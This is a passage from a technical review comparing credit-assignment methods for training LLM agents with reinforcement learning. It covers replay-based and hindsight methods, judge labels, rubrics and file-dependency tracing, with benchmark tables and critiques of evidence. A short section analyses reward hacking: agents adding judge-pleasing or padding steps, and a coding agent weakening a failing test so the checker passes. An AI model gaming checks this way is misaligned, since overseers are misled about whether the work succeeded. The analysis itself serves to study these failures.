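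The next table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on seven question-answering benchmarks, averaged over three seeds. CRR replays selected decisions with one independent continuation each.

| Method | Average score | Generated tokens relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice as many runs | 38.1 | 2.0 |
| GiGPO | 39.3 | 1.0 |
| CRR | 40.3 | 1.7 |
| VinePPO, two continuations per point | 40.8 | 3.2 |
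| TWICE | 42.7 | 1.7 |

When Surio and colleagues gave TWICE independent random numbers but kept everything else the same, it scored 41.2. Sharing random numbers thus accounts for 1.5 of the 5.3 points gained over GRPO. TWICE also chooses where to branch by weighing the predicted chance of different outcomes against the resources needed to finish the run, and branching uniformly instead lowered the score by 0.8 points. The agents made at most eight search calls, and two runs have more opportunities to diverge over dozens of turns.

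### Environments that cannot be reset

All the TWICE and PROVER experiments used environments that a trainer can restore, either simulators or searches of a fixed collection of documents. A coding agent's sandbox is also suitable if the trainer can save and reload its files and running processes. A trainer usually can't restore a live website. If the agent sends an email or buys the last ticket on a flight, a second attempt starts from a different situation, and any difference in reward mixes the effect of the action with the effect of the earlier attempt.

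Tools that only read information are easier to handle. PORTool's agents look up weather, news, flights and share prices, so their branches don't interfere with one another and the trainer only has to feed back the text. The information can still change between branches, which adds noise and may favour one branch if the trainer always runs it later.

Surio and colleagues suggest storing tool responses during a training step, so that repeated requests get the same answer. But an alternative action often sends a new request, which has no stored response. When they made retrieval unreliable by replacing each passage with probability 0.3, $\rho$ fell from 0.57 to 0.36, though TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points. Random variation of this kind leaves the average credit correct. Storing responses doesn't help with purchases, messages or other lasting changes, for which a trainer needs a test copy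 of the service or a simulator. The measured contrast then applies to that substitute, and its usefulness for the real service depends on how closely the two match.

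## Judging each step after the outcome is known

Replaying a run requires an environment that the trainer can restore. Four recent methods avoid this requirement by working only from the record of the finished run. Each uses different evidence to divide credit for the outcome among the steps: the model's own probabilities, a judge's labels, a written rubric, or a log of which files each command read and wrote.

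### HCAPO: how likely the action was, given success

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced hindsight credit assignment in 2019. It compares how often the agent takes an action overall with how often it takes that action in runs that reach a particular outcome. For a pass-or-fail result, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

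In the repair example, the agent picks the right file in half of all runs and in every successful one, so the ratio is 2. It prints the working directory in half of all runs and in half of the successful ones, so the ratio is 1. An exact ratio would distinguish the decisive step from the irrelevant one.

The original method trained a separate model to estimate the hindsight probability. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model instead. Their method, HCAPO, works in four stages:

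1. The trainer adds the successful final state to the prompt and computes the probability the model now gives to each action in the run. The score $\pi_{\text{hind}}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, raised to the power 1/5 to flatten the differences.
2. It divides each score by the average score of the steps in that run and limits the result $\rho_t$ to between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. It multiplies this ratio by the discounted outcome, $Q^H_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R$, with $\gamma = 0.95$.
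4. It standardizes these values over the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. In successful runs, it replaces any negative step term with zero.

In its second stage, HCAPO divides by an average over other steps in other states, whereas the exact ratio divides by the action's ordinary probability in the same state. The table shows the effect on run 1, assuming each action is a single token and the model's hindsight probabilities are exact.

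| Step | Ordinary probability | Probability given success | Exact ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the directory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Reads the failing test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Prints the working directory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Picks the right file | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.03 |

HCAPO gives the decisive choice the same ratio as two steps that the agent always takes. The ratio measures how predictable an action is in hindsight, which depends only partly on whether the action helped.

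The discount can also outweigh the ratio $\rho_t$. It reduces the outcome to 36% for an action 20 turns before the end, while the limits on $\rho_t$ allow at most a 1.5-fold difference between steps. In a failed run, $R$ is zero, so $Q^H_t$ is zero for every step and the model's assessment of the steps has no effect.

Tan and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave low scores to preparatory actions, such as walking to a place or opening a container, even when success depended on them. An optional correction for this averages each step's value with the next step's. Scoring takes little computation because the model only reads existing text, and it took 8.3% of training time.

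### TRIAGE: the role of each step

*TRIAGE* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to give each step one of four labels. Each label has a fixed value $c$.

| Role | What the step does | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Completes a necessary part of the task | +1 |
| Exploration | Reveals something new without completing anything | +0.5 |
| No progress | Changes nothing and does no harm | −0.1 |
| Regression | Does damage, or repeats something without learning from it | −0.5 |

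The judge, Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, sees the task, the step and its result, and up to five steps on either side. It doesn't see the final score. The trainer then computes

$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda c_t,$$

with $\lambda = 0.4$ for search questions and 0.2 for the other tasks, and standardizes the results over the batch.

In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put toilet paper on a hanger. It examined the same toilet seven times and succeeded after 22 steps. Human annotators labelled the last four steps decisive: opening the cabinet that held the paper, taking the paper, carrying it to the hanger and putting it there. They labelled seven other steps as exploration, one as no progress and ten as regression. All ten regression steps were repeats. With these labels, TRIAGE would add 0.2 to each decisive step and subtract 0.1 from each regression step.

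If the run's GRPO advantage were +1, a repeated inspection would still get +0.9 before the final standardization, so the penalty doesn't stop a single successful run from reinforcing its redundant steps. It works over many runs, because the GRPO credit for a harmless repeat tends to cancel out between successes and failures while the −0.1 penalty remains.

The judge's labels matched the annotators' on 16 of the 22 steps. It labeled seven of the ten repeats as repeats and the other three as no progress. Among the last four steps, it labeled opening the cabinet as exploration and carrying the paper to the hanger as no progress, so the carrying step would have lost a little credit.

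In the 18 audited runs, the judge matched the final hand labels on 106 of 135 steps, or 79%. It matched 42 of 43 steps in search runs, 47 of 62 in ALFWorld and only 17 of 30 in WebShop. Two annotators working independently agreed on 88.1% of the steps, and a third person settled their disagreements.

The labels in *TRIAGE* in effect add a second reward for steps that the judge approves of, so they can change what the agent learns to do even with unlimited data. *TRIAGE* argues that the labels leave the policy gradient unbiased, as a baseline does, but a baseline must not depend on the action being judged, and these labels do.

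### DRACO: dividing a fixed total

Many tasks have no program that can check the result. For these, *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric. For each task, a judge (GPT-5.4) proposes criteria from the instructions and from each of the agent's six runs, then merges them into one list. For example, one criterion for a Spotify task was that the agent should use only the user's own playlists. The method drops criteria that all six runs pass. If a run passes $p$ of the remaining criteria and fails $f$, its score is $(p-f)/(p+f)$, and GRPO turns these scores into an advantage $A$ for each run.

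The judge also names the steps responsible for each verdict. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the fraction of the criteria citing it that the run passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight of a step depends on whether the run did better or worse than its group:

$$w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\ 1 - Q_j & \text{if } A < 0.\end{cases}$$

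If step $j$ has $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together have $N$, each token in the step gets

$$a_j = A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}.$$

Multiplying by $n_j$ and summing over the steps gives $AN$, the same total as in GRPO. A step's share of this total depends on its weight, not its length, so the agent gains nothing by making a well-rated step longer. No step's credit can have the opposite sign to the run's advantage, so a mistake in a good run can get zero credit but never a penalty.

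Gandhi and colleagues describe a seven-step run that passed two criteria and failed three. Its score was −0.2, but the other attempts did worse on average, so training reinforced it. The first two steps got 23% of the credit each, because the only criterion citing them passed. Steps 4 and 6, cited by one passed criterion and two failed ones, got 8% each. Step 7, which no criterion cited, got 14%, more than any step cited by a failed criterion.

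Such figures rest on little evidence. The first two steps got their perfect scores from one broad criterion that cited six of the seven steps, and the median number of criteria citing a step is only one. The rule can't distinguish between steps when all the verdicts in a run are the same, as they were in 48% of runs with the task-specific rubrics and 76% with a fixed rubric for all tasks.

### DepGPO: tracing what the checker reads

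Agents that work in a terminal leave more objective evidence. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) record which files each command reads and writes, and which files the checker reads at the end. Their method, DepGPO, works backwards from the checker.

A command that writes to files gets credit equal to the fraction of its written lines that reach the checker. A line reaches the checker if it is still in a file that the checker reads. It also counts if a later command read it and used it to produce another file that matters. A command that only reads gets credit through what it prints. If a later command reuses a printed file path or port number, the method links that command to the first one that printed the value. The credit for reading command $r$ is

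$$q(r) = \sum_c 0.5^{d(r,c)}\, q(c),$$

where $c$ runs over the later writing commands connected to $r$, and $d$ is the number of links between them.

The trainer adds up the credit of the commands in each step, subtracts the run's lowest step total from each sum, and divides the results by their average. The resulting factors average 1. After adjusting for step length, the trainer multiplies the GRPO advantage by these factors. A step whose commands have no recorded link to the checker gets a factor of zero. If every step has some credit, the step with the least gets a factor of zero. A step with no traced commands keeps a factor of 1.

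Suppose that in run 1 both the directory listing and the failing test print the path of the file to repair, and the agent's edit remains in that file.

| Step | Raw credit | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the directory | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Reads the failing test | 0 | 0 |
| Prints the working directory | 0 | 0 |
| Edits the right file | 1 | 2.67 |

The method correctly gives no credit to printing the working directory. But because the listing had already printed the file's path, the method also gives no credit to the failing test, even though the test may have shown the agent which file to edit.

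Failed runs make this worse. If the agent edits the wrong file and the checker never reads it, no command has a link to the checker and every factor returns to 1. So reading the test gets no credit when the run succeeds and the full penalty when it fails. An agent that sometimes skips reading the test could learn to skip it more often.

### Leaving no trace and being useless

These methods treat the same kinds of step very differently.

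| Method | Search that finds nothing | Repeated check | Sound step in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Low score if the known solution makes the search look unnecessary | In a success, keeps at least its GRPO credit | Same hindsight value as a mistake |
| TRIAGE | Small bonus the first time | Small penalty | Small bonus, usually less than the penalty for failing |
| DRACO | Average share unless a criterion cites it | Average share unless a criterion cites it | Smaller share of the penalty, possibly none |
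| DepGPO | Usually zero | Usually zero | Larger share of the penalty if it wrote to a file that the checker reads |

DepGPO's credit measures whether a command is connected to the check, not whether the command was right. If an agent makes one correct edit and one wrong edit to the same file in a failed run, both take a large part of the penalty because both are strongly linked to the check.

TRIAGE at least reduces the penalty for sound steps in failed runs. In one WebShop run, an agent looking for a desk clicked on a Christmas kitchen mat, searched twice more, got the same mat and bought it. The annotators labelled the two new searches as exploration, which would add 0.1 to each. If the run's GRPO advantage were −1, each search would still get −0.9.

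A search that finds nothing can still be very useful. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in module A or module B, and a search of A would reveal it if it were there. The search prints nothing, so the agent repairs B and succeeds. Without the search, the agent would have had to guess, so the search raised its chance of success from 50% to 100%. Repeating the search would produce the same output but wouldn't raise the chance any further.

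The two searches look the same in the log. Neither wrote a file or printed anything that a later command reused, so DepGPO gives both zero. The deletion test in *Every Step Counts* would also count the first search as useless, since removing it from the finished run leaves the repaired file unchanged. Replaying the run from just before the first search would show that search's value. TRIAGE can distinguish the two searches without a replay, because its judge is instructed to label a first inspection as exploration and a repeat as regression.

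For this reason, the share of commands linked to the checker isn't an estimate of decision density. Li and colleagues traced 51 correct reference solutions to tasks in the terminal-work benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the median solution, 57% of commands were linked to what the checker read. Among the 18 solutions with at least five commands, the median was 18%. Some of the remaining commands were probably unnecessary, but the author may have learned from others what not to do.

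HCAPO has a different problem with the search. Suppose the agent searches A in half of its runs, 75% of all runs succeed, and two thirds of the successful runs include the search. The exact hindsight ratio is then 1.33, which correctly favours searching. But HCAPO's prompt includes the finished repair in module B. Searching A has little use once the bug's location is known, so the model may give the search a low probability. The formula requires the frequency of the search in successful runs by agents without this knowledge. Judging a past decision by information that only arrived later is hindsight bias, which could also explain the low scores for preparatory actions.

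TRIAGE limits this bias by hiding the final score and most of the run from the judge. The protection is weaker in short runs. Trained agents finished WebShop tasks in seven or eight steps on average, so the next five steps, which the judge sees, often include the purchase.

### Results

The table shows success rates in percent. The GRPO agent compared with DRACO trained with AppWorld's real unit tests, which DRACO did not use. AppWorld's tasks span nine simulated apps. The τ-bench tasks are customer-service conversations for a bank, and neither agent trained on them. The DepGPO models trained on a set of terminal tasks called SETA.

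| Method | Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| TRIAGE | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 79.6 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| TRIAGE | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 70.1 | 74.3 | 77.2 |
| TRIAGE | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-QA | 43.3 | – | 48.1 |
| DRACO | Qwen3.6-27B | AppWorld | 80.0 | – | 85.3 |
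| DRACO | Qwen3.6-27B | τ-bench | 17.6 | – | 20.4 |
| DepGPO | Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 25.2 |
| DepGPO | Qwen3.6-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 25.1 | 16.6 | 37.8 |

HCAPO clearly beats GRPO but is practically tied with GiGPO. Tan and colleagues copied the baseline scores from earlier papers instead of training those agents themselves. Averaging neighbouring steps raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 96.9% on ALFWorld, but raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

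The evidence for TRIAGE is stronger because it comes from ten training runs per method on ALFWorld and WebShop. Calling the judge nearly doubles the time per training step, but GRPO with twice as many training steps reached only 83.7% on ALFWorld and 73.4% on WebShop. When the same judge gave each agent step a single progress score instead of a role, the agent scored 84.8% and 72.1%. Removing the penalty for regression lowered TRIAGE to 81.4% and 73.1%, so most of its gain depends on that penalty.

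In DRACO, only part of the improvement comes from dividing credit among steps. The untrained model solved 69.4% of the AppWorld tasks. Training it on random rewards raised this to 74.0%, and training with task-specific rubrics but no step credit raised it to 82.1%. Step credit added another 3.2 points with those rubrics, but only 0.8 points with the fixed rubric. Each version had one training run, so differences of this size are uncertain. Gandhi and colleagues point out that better performance doesn't prove that the credit went to the right steps.

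DepGPO has the largest gains, but they are measured against GRPO, which is a weak baseline here. The smaller model scored 15.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before reinforcement learning, and GRPO lowered that score. GRPO's updates were exactly zero in 43 of the last 45 training steps of that run, so part of DepGPO's lead comes from avoiding this collapse. The strongest other method, which limits how far each update can change the policy, scored 15.4%.

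The link to the checker also explains only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues gave full credit to every command that wrote a file, whether or not the checker read the result, the agent still scored 18.7%, which preserved about half of the full method's improvement over GRPO. Removing the credit for reading commands lowered the full method's score from 25.2% to 21.4%.

### Unreliable judges

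Using a poor judge can be worse than using none. With reasoning turned off, TRIAGE's judge rarely recognized redundant or harmful steps in successful runs. Its F1 score for these steps, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 86 to 29 out of 100. The agent trained with this judge scored 76.8% on ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop, below plain GRPO on both. Doubling the regression penalty also lowered the score, as expected if some penalized steps were mislabelled.

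Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the agent's own model could replace GPT-5.4 as the judge. The replacement cut the cost of judging from \$1,607 to \$316 per training run, and the agent scored 81.1% on AppWorld. To compare the two judges, they gave a simpler version of the self-judge the same scoring calls that GPT-5.4 had handled in an earlier training run. The verdicts agreed 89.4% of the time, but the self-judge passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed.

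The self-judge also became more lenient during training, wrongly passing 22.1% of failed criteria in the first quarter and 34.9% in the last. The agent had trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts, so it had not learned to exploit this leniency, but an agent trained on its own verdicts would have had an incentive to.

### Steps that only look useful

Once a judge's assessment affects training, an agent can gain by taking steps that look good to the judge. The strength of this incentive depends on how the method combines the assessment with the outcome.

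TRIAGE adds a bonus of +0.1 for exploration. If opening one more drawer has no effect on success, its GRPO credit averages out to about zero, but the bonus remains. The agent is therefore likely to open more drawers than it needs to, unless a decisive step is available, which earns more.

DRACO can still have this problem, even though it adds no bonus and its total credit is fixed, because its weights treat good and bad runs differently. Suppose the judge always approves of printing the working directory, so that step has a quality of 1. The step gets positive credit in every run that scores above its group's average and zero in every other run. GRPO would have given it equal and opposite credit in the two cases, but under DRACO its average credit is positive, so the agent learns to print the directory more often. Because the total is fixed, this credit comes at the expense of other steps.

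DepGPO multiplies the advantage by a factor that no judge sets, so the agent can't gain credit by misleading a judge. If a useless step has the same factor in successes and failures, its credit still averages to zero as long as the agent's chance of success at that point equals the group's average. After a correct repair, the chance is higher and every step's credit is positive. A command that adds comments to the repaired file could then get a large factor because its lines remain in a file that the checker reads, and the agent would learn to add comments instead of stopping.

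HCAPO has no outside judge either, but its score is the probability that the model itself gives to an action. Training makes well-scored actions more probable, which is likely to raise their scores in the next round whether or not they help. Tan and colleagues report that the share of redundant actions fell during training, but they define a redundant action as one with a low hindsight score. Run length is more independent evidence, and on WebShop HCAPO's agents took about 5.8 steps on average, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

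The other judged methods also led to shorter runs. On ALFWorld, TRIAGE reduced the average length of completed runs from 24.5 steps with GRPO to 21.9. On AppWorld, DRACO's agents took 14.7 turns, compared with 16.4 without step credit. This is evidence that the agents weren't simply padding their runs. They may still have replaced useful steps with ones the judge rated higher, which none of these studies tested.

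A log and a judge can also fail on the same step for different reasons. If a coding agent weakens a failing test and the checker runs that test, DepGPO gives the edit full credit because its lines remain in a file the checker reads. A judge that reads the edit could label it harmful, but it could also accept the agent's explanation that the test was wrong.

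## Tests of whether finer credit finds the right steps and improves agents

Whether credit matches a step's real effect needs to be tested separately from whether the agent improves. An agent can improve without accurate credit, and accurate credit may add little when large batches already average out the noise. Papers on credit assignment usually report that agents trained with a new method succeed more often, and many present this as a sign that the method found the steps that mattered.

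### Comparing credit with replays

Nobody knows the true effect of each step in a real task, so Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured it by replay. The study used 43 runs in ALFWorld by a 7-billion-parameter model that had no training on the tasks, and took four turns spread across each run. At each of these 172 turns, Zhang restored the state, executed either the original action or one of four alternatives, and had the model finish the run 16 times. A turn's measured effect is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang then repeated all the replays with new random numbers, for a total of

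$$43 \times 4 \times 5 \times 16 \times 2 = 27{,}520$$

continuations.

The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.74, but their rank correlation, which compares only the order of the turns, was 0.33 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.52). A few turns with large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation. The rank correlation counts every turn equally, so it can be low when most turns have almost no effect and their order is mostly chance. This explanation would fit a low decision density. In the second set, only three of 172 effects were clearly different from zero. Replays on this scale can therefore identify a few decisive turns but can't reliably rank the rest.

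Zhang also compared two kinds of credit with the effects measured in an earlier set of replays, which had only three continuations per action. One was an adaptation of HCAPO's hindsight score, and the other came from a 72-billion-parameter judge that rated each step −1, 0 or 1. For HCAPO's score, the median rank correlation within a run was 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08), so there was no sign that it tracked the measured effects. For the judge it was 0.11 (0.03 to 0.17), which is small but unlikely to be chance. Noisy measurements lower any correlation, so the judge's true correlation may be higher. With 16 continuations per action, the judge's median rose to 0.78, but because of ties it could be computed in only 13 of the 43 runs, and the interval extended down to zero.

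Credit could still help decide where to retry a failed run. In each of 30 failed runs, Zhang picked the turn with the lowest score, used the first set of replays to choose the best alternative action there, and measured its success with the second set. With HCAPO's score, this alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action (0.6 to 20.6). But the same procedure also works at a randomly chosen turn. Turns picked by HCAPO's score led to only 3.3 points more success than random ones (−2.1 to 13.3), and those picked by the judge to 3.5 points more (0 to 9.0). The gain over the original action could therefore come mostly from choosing a good alternative action rather than from choosing the turn.

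These intervals do not rule out a useful effect, and the study covers only one model in one environment, with adapted versions of both scores. A small training test was even less informative. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent for six updates, once with the hindsight information and once without. The agents solved 70 and 72 of 128 tasks, down from 77 before training. With hindsight, only 7 of 96 groups contained runs with different rewards, so the agent had little to learn from.

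### Spreading credit evenly

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training works better when credit goes to particular turns. Their main experiment used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves customers of a simulated shop and a checker compares the final database with the correct one. For each seed, they collected one batch of runs and used it to give each of several copies of a 14-billion-parameter model a single update. Sharing the batch removes differences in the data but limits the experiment to the start of training.

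One copy learned from pass-or-fail results. The others learned from a partial score, the share of required database changes that a run had made. These copies differed from each other only in which turns received the resulting advantage. The table shows the share of required changes each copy got right on new tasks.

| Reward and credited turns | Score (mean of five seeds) |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2% |
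| Pass or fail, every turn | 48.4% |
| Partial score, every turn | 56.3% |
| Partial score, only turns that made progress | 51.0% |
| Partial score, random turns | 51.3% (four seeds) |

In all five seeds, crediting only the turns that made progress was worse than crediting every turn. Moving that credit to random turns made no detectable difference, but the interval ran from 7 points worse to 10 points better, which is too wide to show that the two are equally good.

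The second benchmark, BFCL, tests function calling, and its checker inspects the state after every turn. With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight seeds, crediting only the steps visible to the checker lowered success by 3.6 points compared with crediting every turn, and crediting random turns lowered it by 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods was within 3.1 points of zero on either side. With a tool-trained Llama model, crediting only checker-visible steps also did worse than crediting every turn, by 4.8 points over 32 seeds.

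Zhou and colleagues explain these results by *coverage*. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement before it can write the exchange to the database. Only the write changes anything the checker can see. In 98% of the τ²-bench runs, all the measurable progress came at a single turn, while success required five to eight tool calls. Credit for that turn alone does nothing to reinforce the look-ups. They describe a checker by its *verifier information density*,

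$$V_d = \frac{k}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of steps that success requires and $k$ is the number whose correctness the checker reveals. This is about 0.15 for τ²-bench and 0.4 for BFCL. A checker that inspects only the state of the environment can't raise it much, because reading leaves no trace there.

Giving credit to random turns does worse for a different reason. If every turn is equally likely to receive the credit, the average update is the same as if the trainer had spread that total evenly across turns. Random placement therefore adds noise, whereas crediting only the steps a checker can see leaves out the same kinds of steps every time. Similar scores for the two methods don't mean that the checker's information is worthless.

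### Matching the total credit

The main comparisons also differ in total credit. A run whose ten turns each receive the full advantage gets ten times as much credit as a run that puts one advantage on a single turn. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting every update to the same size, then ran a separate test with equal totals, using the Llama-based model on BFCL with 20 seeds. The table gives differences from spreading the same total over all turns.

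| Credited turns | Difference in success (points) |
|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 |
| Steps visible to the checker (about 3) | −1.7 |
| The same number of random turns | −0.3 |
| All tool calls (5 to 6) | +1.0 |
| Every turn, each with the full advantage | +3.3 |

Putting all the credit on one turn clearly hurt. Crediting only the checker-visible steps lost 1.7 points, which could be chance, but widening the credit from those steps to all tool calls gained 2.7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. So how much of the run receives credit seems to matter.

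But it accounts for only part of the original gap. Checker-visible credit scored 5.0 points below the usual rule of giving every turn the full advantage, and 3.3 of those points remain when the smaller total is spread over all turns. Zhou and colleagues attribute these 3.3 points to the scale of the credit. Run length may also contribute, because dividing a run's advantage by its number of turns makes long runs count for less, as trajectory averaging does.

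According to the coverage account, even spreading should win when three conditions hold:

- The checker reveals few of the necessary steps. In a simulated 12-turn task, targeted credit overtook even credit only when $V_d$ exceeded about 0.8.
- The agent completes the necessary steps often enough to learn from them. A 4-billion-parameter model did so in 24% of runs, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion one, and showed no difference between the ways of assigning credit.
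- The partial score distinguishes between runs. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench it hardly did, and again there was no difference.

The simulation is the only evidence that concentrated credit works better than even credit when the checker reveals nearly everything. When Zhou and colleagues gave the credit rule extra information about which look-ups were correct, concentrated credit still did no better than even credit for an 8-billion-parameter model. They take this as further support for spreading credit evenly, but it also means the predicted reversal has yet to appear in a language model.

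### Evidence that placement matters

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a shuffling test with the opposite result. Its method, GACA, mixes two kinds of credit at each step: the whole-run advantage $A^E$ from GRPO and the same-state advantage $A^S_t$ from GiGPO. The mixture is

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E + \lambda_t A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1),$$

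where $c_t$ measures how improbable the agent's response was compared with its other responses in the run. An average response has $c_t = 1$ and gets a weight of 0.75 on the same-state advantage. More surprising responses rely on it more heavily.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GACA reached a success rate of 96.88%. When the trainer shuffled the scores $c_t$ among the steps of each run, success fell to 88.54%. Shuffling keeps the same set of weights in each run, so the drop suggests that it matters which step gets which weight.

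Part of the drop from shuffling the scores may have another cause. A fixed weight of 0.75, close to GACA's average, gave 92.41%, which is 3.9 points better than shuffling. If shuffling only removed the scores' information, the two should have done about equally well. Either random weights are themselves harmful or results vary this much between training runs. GACA's 4.5-point gain over the fixed weight is a better estimate of what the scores contribute.

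Even that estimate is uncertain, because the 96.88% comes from one training run. The researchers evaluated the agent every five updates for 300 updates, then used the same scores to choose the best checkpoint and to report its result. The "±0.64" is the spread of three evaluations of that checkpoint. After 150 updates, the agent's average was 92.19%, with individual evaluations ranging from 89.1% to 97.7%.

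The paper also used replays to compare a higher-scoring step with a lower-scoring one in each of 32 runs. Two fresh responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the higher-scoring steps and 10.4% at the lower-scoring ones, so the agent's actions do vary more where scores are higher. But the choice of action didn't clearly matter more there. The estimated variation in expected return between actions was 0.08 lower at the higher-scoring steps, with an interval for the difference from −0.36 to 0.20. This was a weak test, since all eight attempts produced the same action at 47 of the 64 steps. GACA's scores may improve training, but there is no good evidence that they do so by finding the decisive steps.

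*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures progress more directly. On AppWorld, it reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn. If $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of checks passed after turn $t$, the turn's reward is $r_t = 0.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$. ProCredit then credits each turn with the final outcome plus all the progress from that turn onward, minus the average of this sum over the group's turns. It adds the result to a GRPO advantage based on the run's outcome and total progress.

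The table shows the share of test tasks completed, with the spread over three training runs.

| Credit | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
| GRPO, outcome and final progress | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 74.8 ± 2.5 | 76.4 ± 1.4 |
| ProCredit by token | 63.2 ± 3.7 | 74.6 ± 4.8 | 78.5 ± 3.6 |
| ProCredit by turn | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

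Turn-level credit beat token-level credit by 8.3 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the middle one, though the second gap is smaller than the spread of the token-level runs. The two tied for the largest model. The token-level version uses no additional information. It gradually lowers the credit from the first token to the last within a turn that makes progress. The comparison is therefore a reason not to divide credit more finely than the evidence allows, but it doesn't test whether ProCredit picks the right turns.

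Comparing ProCredit with GRPO that includes final progress comes closer to such a test. Both give a run the same total score, but only ProCredit accounts for when the progress happened, and it leads by 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points. However, it does this by adding a second advantage, which also changes the amount of credit. Shuffling the progress among turns would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of amount, but Ma and colleagues did not try it.

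Discounting had a larger effect than any of these changes for the two bigger models. Reducing a turn's credit by 5% for every turn that followed it lowered ProCredit's scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points. With this discount, an early turn gets less credit in a long successful run than in a short one, and the agents learned to stop before finishing the harder tasks.

### Why the results differ

The differences below are for the first version named minus the second.

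| Comparison | Benchmark | Model size | Training | Runs per version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that made progress or every turn | τ²-bench | 14B | one update | 5 | −5.3 |
| Checker-visible steps or every turn | BFCL | 8B | one update | 8 | −3.6 |
| GACA's scores in place or shuffled | ALFWorld | 1.5B | up to 300 updates | 1 reported | +8.3 |
| ProCredit by turn or by token | AppWorld | 4B, 9B, 35B | full training | 3 | +8.3, +3.6, +0.2 |

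Model size alone can't explain the disagreement, since the models that did worse with targeted credit fall within the size range of the models that ProCredit improved. Training length might explain it, because the method that is ahead after one update may not be ahead after hundreds of updates.

A more likely explanation is that the methods treat the remaining steps differently. In the experiments on τ²-bench and BFCL, targeting left most turns with no credit, whereas GACA and ProCredit still give credit to the turns they don't single out. GACA changes only the mixture, and in its trained agent's runs 96% of steps shared an observation with at least one other step, so nearly all could be compared with another step from the same state. In ProCredit, a look-up just before a successful write gets the same credit as the write, because all the progress is still to come at both steps.

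On BFCL, Zhou and colleagues tested nearly the same rule as ProCredit's, crediting each turn in proportion to the progress from that turn onward. It scored highest of the eight versions they compared. Over five seeds, it was 4.5 points ahead of checker-visible credit (0.3 to 8.7) and 2.5 points ahead of spreading the same total credit evenly (−1.9 to 6.9). So the evidence against targeting applies much more to methods that remove credit from the steps leading up to visible progress than to methods that adjust credit around a shared outcome.

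ProCredit gives a pointless query before the write as much credit as a necessary look-up, since neither changes the checks. This protects the necessary steps, but only because the method does not distinguish them from useless ones.

### Budgets, seeds and baselines

Chenchen Zhang's survey includes an audit of what 42 papers on credit assignment report. The audit gives an idea of common practice, though the papers are not a random sample.

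| What the papers report | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that scores whole runs | 40 |
| Test that removes or changes the credit component | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget as the baseline | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| Results from repeated training | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation only | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all the papers include an ablation, but only ten repeated the training, and nine of those are among the 27 papers on agents or multi-agent systems. If each version is trained only once, an ablation can't distinguish a component's effect from luck. Evaluation also adds noise. When Zhou and colleagues re-evaluated four trained models on the same 19 tasks, the scores changed by −4 to +16 points. They therefore compared methods only within the same evaluation batch.

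Fewer than half of the papers fully matched the baseline's budget. Methods that sample continuations or call a judge use computation that could have gone into more ordinary runs, so PROVER's control with a matched budget is valuable. Even with matched budgets, a result may hold only at the batch size tested, since PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared in large batches.

How much a method gains can also depend on the baseline. For the largest model on AppWorld, ProCredit beat GRPO by 3.7 points but RLOO by only 0.2, though both baselines give every turn the same credit.

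### Small models on short tasks

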